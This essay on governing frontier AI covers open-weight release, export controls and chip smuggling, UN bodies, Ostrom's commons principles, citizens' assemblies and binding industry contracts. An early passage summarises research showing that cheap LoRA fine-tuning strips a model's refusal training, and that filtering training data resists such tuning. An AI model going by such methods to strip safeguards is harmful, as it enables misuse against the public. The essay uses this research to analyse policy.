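The weights of an AI model are a file of numbers. A model with a trillion of them, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once the developer publishes the file, others can copy it, share it and run it without contacting the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that many governments support, therefore treats release as irreversible. It also notes that safeguards are easier to remove from models released this way, and that people can use these models without being monitored.

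Removing a model's safeguards can be very cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to make Meta's open-weight model comply with almost all the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. A developer that hosts its own model can respond to such a discovery by changing the filters or switching the model off. In June 2026, the US government demanded that Anthropic do so. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials acted after Amazon told them that Fable 5 would reveal software weaknesses when asked to fix code. thezvi thought the demand absurd, because any good programming model can fix code. Even a sensible order of this kind would be useless against an open-weight model.

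Authorities can still restrict an open-weight model. They can order websites to delete the weights and cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would affect most ordinary businesses. Large models also need expensive hardware to run at a useful speed, so a government could ask the few companies that rent it out to watch for misuse. None of these measures would stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group from using a copy it had already saved.

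The only good time to limit an open-weight model is therefore before release, when the developer controls it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and released the model on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, Kimi led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

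No foreign regulator made Moonshot do this. The company gave up some performance in a skill that customers value, which counts against the view that Chinese developers will never restrain themselves. But the sacrifice was modest. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot avoided about a sixth of the increase and published a model that had the rest.

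Moonshot's method may last longer than its effect on the score suggests, because a model that never learned something is harder to make dangerous than one that learned to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models resisted further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than models with ordinary safeguards could. They could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, since much of it is ordinary programming that a useful model has to learn.

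If Moonshot had removed nothing, neither California nor the EU could have done much about it. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, and its exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk. The Commission could fine Moonshot but would struggle to collect if the company had no property in Europe. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already made. In the deterrence condition, S is close to zero for such a company unless its own government cooperates.

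### Export controls

The United States can affect Chinese developers without China's consent by withholding chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of some of their own chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this approach to models with a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026.

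The chip controls have had an effect. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's to do the same work.

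A gap of that size does not keep China out of frontier AI. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to power about 700,000 H100s. Its newer chips do more with the same power, so seven per cent of its computing capacity is equivalent to at least 50,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Under the controls, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and have less capacity to serve customers, but any of the better-equipped ones could train a model as large as most of 2026's Claude models.

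Smuggling narrows the gap further, because chips that are easy to count in a factory are hard to follow through a chain of resellers. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long played down the problem, but he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

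Companies can also gain some capability by training their models on the outputs of foreign ones, which export controls on chips do not prevent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that their own models could learn from. This kind of training also complicates compute thresholds, because a model that learns from a stronger one needs less training of its own, and California's definition does not mention the computing used to train the stronger model.

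Supporters of export controls argue that each month of American lead gives careful developers a month to slow down without losing. Critics answer that the controls push China to build its own industry, and there is evidence for this too. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. If Huawei catches up, the United States will lose this leverage, though Huawei would presumably have tried to catch up even without the controls.

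Export controls are a blunt way to limit dangerous models. They reduce how much a Chinese company can train but give it no reason to test its models, since a careful company gets no more chips than a reckless one. The US government could offer chips in exchange for inspections or common safety rules. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he asked for 25% of the revenue instead.

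### The United Nations and the network of institutes

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and report yearly on the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not recommend a limit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others for discussions, which its co-chairs summarize. Meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a developer or bind a state, and their remit excludes military uses.

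The panel can still be useful to governments without their own evaluators, which is most of them. But it has no right to obtain a developer's data, so it has to rely largely on what companies and national institutes publish.

Those institutes have a network, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member. The institutes run joint tests on questions such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. This matters for any future rules because two countries cannot enforce a common limit if their tests give different results. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had made a similar change earlier that year. In June 2026, according to thezvi in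 *AI #172*, the US government told the American institute to stop publishing its evaluations, which leaves the other members with fewer results to compare.

### Washington, London and Beijing

The United States opposes common rules most openly. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Parts of the American AI industry now want more cooperation than their government does. thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' call for an international effort to pace AI.

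Britain has done more than most countries to start international work on AI safety but has been wary of commitments. It hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, pays for much of the shared science and now coordinates the network of institutes. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. It has no binding law on frontier models that other countries could copy.

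China supports common rules in principle and wants the UN to be the main place for making them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. China already makes companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, so it could enforce a limit on Moonshot far more easily than anyone else could. But much of that assessment concerns political content. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China objected to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, clearly meaning American export controls. Beijing would probably ask Washington to relax them as part of any serious agreement.

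The United States and China have agreed on narrow points. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the hotline for AI incidents followed in 2026. None of these agreements requires either country to let the other check anything.

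An agreement to limit frontier training would need such checks, and many proposals rely on counting chips. backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for these proposals, because secret projects may need fewer chips than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this to a third. That would still take about 32,000 H100s running for three months, and inspectors could find such a site today. With sixfold efficiency gains each year, they would be looking for a site with about 5,400 chips by the end of 2027.

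## Shared bodies that could make binding decisions

A developer makes the final decision under a safety framework, and a government makes it under laws and export controls. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed shared resources themselves. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world contradict the idea that governments always look after shared resources better than users do. In laboratory experiments, anonymous players took too much from a common pool when they could not talk. They took less once they could talk, although nobody could enforce their agreements.

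One of her best-known examples is the Swiss village of Törbel. *Ostrom's Eight Design Principles for a Successfully Managed Commons* (Wurtz, 2022) contrasts it with Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", his theory that self-interested herders would inevitably ruin a shared pasture. In 1517 Törbel's villagers ruled that nobody could send more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fines.

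Ostrom did not claim that communities can always do without the state. Early in her career she studied water producers near Los Angeles who were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was seeping into the aquifer. They negotiated an agreement to pump less, which took effect only when the owners of most of the water rights had signed. A court then made the cuts binding. This combination of limits set by users and enforcement by a court is probably the closest precedent for what shared stewardship of AI would need.

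### Ostrom's principles and frontier AI

Ostrom found eight design principles that lasting commons tend to share, which *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarizes. One is clear boundaries, so that everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to AI, where a group has to settle what it is pooling (a body of text, a model's weights or computing time) and who belongs. Groups can do this for their own data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, licenses its language recordings on terms meant to benefit Māori. But the licence covers only those recordings, and OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on other Māori audio from the web. For frontier models, it is hard to say who belongs, since a handful of companies build them and almost everyone may be affected.

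Two more principles are that rules should fit local conditions and that small groups should be nested within larger ones. Like subsidiarity, they are better suited to decisions about how people use AI than to decisions about training it.

Ostrom also found that the people a rule affects should be able to help change it. Frontier AI falls far short of this. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise them, the five developers' policy proposals give no vote to anyone outside companies and governments.

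In a well-run commons, the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. A farmer who is next in line for water soon notices if a neighbour leaves the gate open. But the public can't see a training run, and Anthropic's internal evaluators answer to Anthropic. Sanctions in a commons usually start small and grow with repeated offences, which works because one stolen turn of water does little damage and the neighbours learn whom to watch. With AI, the first serious breach could be catastrophic. A shared body could still start with small sanctions for procedural faults, such as a late incident report or a refused inspection, but it would also need the power to stop a training run at once.

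Under the last two principles, users need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, unlike a lawsuit that takes years, and governments must respect users' right to organise. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks told the AI labs that they were free to slow down on their own, while China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. Sacks's statement allows an agreement among developers but does not protect it from competition law.

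Frontier AI also differs from a fishery because one person's use of a model does not leave less of it for others. Ostrom reserved the term "common-pool resource" for things like fish and groundwater, where each person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the time left to prepare for dangerous capabilities, since every developer that speeds up leaves less of it for everyone.

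The more serious difference is that a teacher in Lagos can't retaliate against OpenAI the way fishers can retaliate against each other. A fisher who takes too much harms people who can do the same in return, so each has a reason to keep to the rules. Having few developers should make it easier for them to reach an agreement, but the many people affected need some other source of power over them.

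### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In their 23 September essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier labs and national governments.

The essay compares the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt and rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model for it. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

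In the table of payoffs for developers A and B, racing alone was worth 4 and joint restraint 3. Landemore thinks a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. If that lead is worth 2.5, a developer that puts the chance of its rival holding back at q expects 1 + 2q from holding back and 2 + 0.5q from racing, so holding back is better once q exceeds two thirds. With five rivals, any one of which could undo the shared slowdown by racing, the developer would have to be about 92% sure of each, because 0.92^5 is roughly two thirds. Developers could therefore hold back without the threat of a penalty, but only if they trusted each other a great deal. If a developer or a government values a lone lead at 4, as Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests, it does better by racing however much it trusts its rivals.

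Landemore wants to build trust through verification and a witness all sides believe, a role she gives to the assembly. Outside evaluators can verify, but she doubts that evaluators chosen by the labs and using the labs' own thresholds can reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly's members could not interpret training logs themselves, so they would need to choose the evaluators and the thresholds. That would be a real improvement on letting developers choose both, though everyone would still depend on what the evaluators could see.

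Assemblies of this kind select members by lot, a method called sortition, and then adjust the sample to match the population. A global climate assembly did this in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 places, weighted by population, asked local groups to recruit candidates near each one, and drew the final members by lottery. An assembly of 100 chosen this way would have about 17 members each from China and India and four from the United States. The US government would be very unlikely to let such a body decide when an American company may train a model. Members in China would find it difficult to act independently, because the authorities could influence who took part and punish them for what they said.

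A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a wider mandate and a timetable in three tiers:

1. Within months, AI systems with hundreds of millions of users ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and draft a minimal statement from the answers.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
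3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text. The UN would convene it.

The result would bind governments and companies only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and ignoring it would damage a government's or company's reputation. Landemore adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That threat would work on most countries but not on the United States, which controls much of the chip supply.

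The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a discouraging precedent if limits are needed quickly. The UN adopted it in 1948, but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not take effect until 1976. Amodei fears an attack within 6 to 12 months. Landemore concedes that such a norm gains weight over decades, but replies that the alternative is no norm at all.

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global citizens' assembly, though it would deal with climate first. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for citizen deliberation to have a place in international governance. In July 2026, it sent the UN's Global Dialogue suggestions for the Dialogue's next meeting.

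### What governments did with assemblies' advice

Advocates of citizens' assemblies usually cite Ireland as a success. One Project's *How to Make AI*, for example, credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking long deadlocks over marriage and abortion. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018.

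Neither body could bind the state. A parliamentary committee reviewed the abortion proposals, the government drafted the amendment, and voters decided whether to adopt it. The government also left most of the first convention's recommendations off the ballot, and voters rejected one that it did include, a lower minimum age for presidents. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording. An Irish assembly's proposals therefore depend on a referendum for their force, and nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on frontier AI.

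In France, President Macron promised that the proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The 150 members met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and his government weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. Totals of how many proposals survived mean little, because the government can count a weakened proposal as carried out while a member counts it as abandoned. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

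Belgium has made assemblies permanent. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes committees at the Brussels regional parliament in which 45 citizens sit with 15 members of parliament. Elected politicians still decide whether to adopt the committees' proposals. In November 2026, about 150 citizens from all 27 EU member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after discussing subjects that included AI. The Commission promised even less than the Brussels system offers. The recommendations will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

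In Michigan, by contrast, citizens chosen by lot make the final decision. In 2018, voters amended the state constitution to transfer the drawing of electoral districts from politicians to 13 citizens picked at random from applicants. Equality by Lot's *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* notes that the amendment also guarantees the commission money and its own lawyers, and bars political insiders. The commission still has to obey the law, and in December 2023 federal judges ordered it to redraw 13 districts around Detroit because it had relied too heavily on race. Michigan shows that ordinary people can hold real power over a technical subject that powerful people care about, although it took a constitutional amendment to give them that power.

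### Public input to model values

Developers have also run consultations of their own, mostly about how a model should behave. They kept the final decision each time.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small-group discussion online | Whether to change its rules |
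| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposing principles and voting on one another's | Which statements to admit, how to merge them and whether to use the model |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Grants for prototypes of public consultation | Whether to adopt any prototype |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Ranking a model's possible answers | Which differences from its own rules to act on |
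| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Interviews by an AI | What to do with the answers |

Collective Constitutional AI went furthest, because Anthropic trained a model on the result. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and used Polis, an online tool that finds statements on which otherwise divided groups agree. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed statements they found hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest as instructions. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public version showed less bias in tests of social stereotypes than the one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

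That was an experiment on a small model, but in 2024 Anthropic took one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, into the constitution of Claude 3. This is a documented case of the public changing a product, though only by one principle, which Anthropic chose. Landemore complains that when Anthropic wrote a new constitution in January 2026, it relied on a small internal team, the model itself and a few outside experts. She advised OpenAI on its 2023 programme and thinks the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

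OpenAI's 2025 survey had more direct results. The company compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. It revised some passages where they disagreed and put off or declined other changes. The survey gives some evidence that a company will accept the public's view when it gives up little by doing so.

None of these exercises addressed whether to train or release a frontier model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that online platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to the outcome. No developer is known to have promised in advance to follow the result of a consultation. California has started a consultation that the industry does not run, an online deliberation on AI's effect on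 work and society. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, presents it as a working example of Landemore's second tier.

### A seat in law

A legislature could give a shared body a vote or a veto that developers must respect. German law already does this inside companies. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the employees elect, to introduce technology that monitors staff. If the two sides cannot agree, a board with a neutral chair and equal numbers from each side makes a binding decision. No state official makes the decision, although the state sets the procedure. A board like this would also provide a way to resolve deadlocks, which Leo's account of shared responsibility leaves open.

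An American version would face two constitutional obstacles. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest, because it gave private parties power over their competitors. The Constitution also limits who may appoint federal officers with significant authority, and it does not provide for appointment by lottery. Congress could let an assembly advise an agency and require the agency to respond publicly, but the agency would then make the final decision, as in ordinary regulation. A state has more freedom, as Michigan has shown.

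### A contract or a charter

A company can also bind itself. In early 2024, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's board with a worldwide citizens' assembly. This is legally possible, because a special share like the one that gives Anthropic's founders their majority could instead give an assembly a veto. Anthropic's trust is a weaker version of the same idea, with trustees in place of citizens.

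Meta has tried a narrower arrangement. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 with money from a separate trust, makes binding decisions about individual posts but can only advise on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. Meta let the board overrule it on single posts but kept control of the decisions that affect its business. An AI developer would be tempted to do the same, letting a citizens' body decide how Claude or ChatGPT talks about divorce but keeping for itself the decision about when to train the next model.

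A contract among several parties is harder to escape. In April 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed an agreement on factory safety that more than 200 brands eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice. One brand settled in 2018 for $2.3 million.

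The Bangladesh agreement is the best evidence that a shared body can have enforcement power without becoming a government agency. It had much more authority and much stronger sanctions than the White House Accord or the Faith-AI Covenant. But it bound only those who signed, and Walmart and Gap set up a separate scheme that gave unions no enforcement power. The brands were also policing their suppliers, which is easier than policing themselves. For AI, the comparable signatories would be the banks, hospitals and software firms that buy from developers. If enough of them promised to drop any developer that defied a joint safety committee, the developer would lose customers whether or not it had signed.

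The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should write the rules, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. Independence makes rules fairer, but the brands in Bangladesh obeyed because they had signed an enforceable contract, and they signed because a disaster had frightened their customers.

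### Conditions on money

Governments could set conditions on the AI they buy without imposing any new duty on developers. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from submissions by labs, researchers and the public, and only models trained on one of the three would qualify for federal contracts. The US government's AI testing centre would assess the submissions but not choose among them. Frazier expects few labs to give up such lucrative business, and hopes large private customers will adopt the same standard.

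The events of early 2026 cast doubt on the first expectation. Anthropic gave up a defence contract worth up to $200 million rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. That sum is 0.4% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. Losing all federal work would hurt more, and the loss would be much larger if private buyers followed the government. Frazier's council would also govern a model's values but not the pace of training, so a company could comply fully and still race its competitors.

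Insurers would also have an interest in training and testing, because they pay when an AI agent breaks into somebody's network. An insurer of AI developers could require them to obey a shared safety board, much as the nuclear industry's insurer does with INPO. But insurers have so far tended to withdraw. In late 2025, several asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. A company that can operate without insurance can ignore an insurer's conditions, unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

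Shareholders have little hope of making a company accept the decisions of an outside safety body if its founders control the votes. Lenders are in a better position, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres cannot outvote its bondholders. A loan agreement could require the developer to accept the body's decisions or repay early. But lenders care more about getting their money back than about safe AI, and a long pause in training might threaten repayment. They would probably support inspections and incident reporting more readily than a veto on the next model.

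### Capture, delay and mandate

Choosing members by lottery makes a body hard to capture in advance, because a company cannot know whom to lobby. The company can still influence whoever writes the briefings, chooses the experts and frames the questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out that AI labs have funded research on such assemblies. Landemore's first tier would give companies another way to influence the result, because their own models would question the public and summarise the answers. She acknowledges this danger and cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of average people in the 88 countries it compared.

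Michigan's safeguards address part of the objection, because a body with guaranteed funding, its own lawyers and no industry insiders can choose its own experts. Members can also take over the agenda, as they did in Connecticut's assembly on property taxes, according to Equality by Lot's *NPR / Planet Money Coverage of Sortition & Citizens’ Assembly in Connecticut*.

An assembly's speed also depends on its design. France's convention took about nine months, but Equality by Lot's *Allocracy* describes a citizens' assembly in Los Angeles that deliberated for 26 hours over four days in early 2026. Even that is too slow for an attack in progress. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay of August 2026, suggests that assemblies should set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to them. For releases, a developer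 that may go ahead unless the members object in time benefits from every delay, while one that must wait for their consent has a reason to give them information quickly.

The objection about mandate is the hardest to answer. Voters don't choose members drawn by lot and can't remove them at the next election. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, concludes that her plan to rescue democracy would strip it of what makes it democratic. Small samples are also a problem. With 100 members, chance alone can move the result about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 54 to 46 is weak evidence of what the public would have decided. A two-thirds requirement helps, because an evenly divided public would produce such a majority by chance less than once in a thousand draws.

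Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that Americans' low trust in both technology executives and the federal government is a reason to involve the public. But he also cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to either, which doesn't show support for choosing decision-makers by lottery. A stronger argument for a body chosen by lottery is that voters can give it a mandate, as they did in Michigan. Californians can also amend their constitution by ballot initiative, and could give such a body a veto over frontier training in their state, though people elsewhere would have no vote on it.
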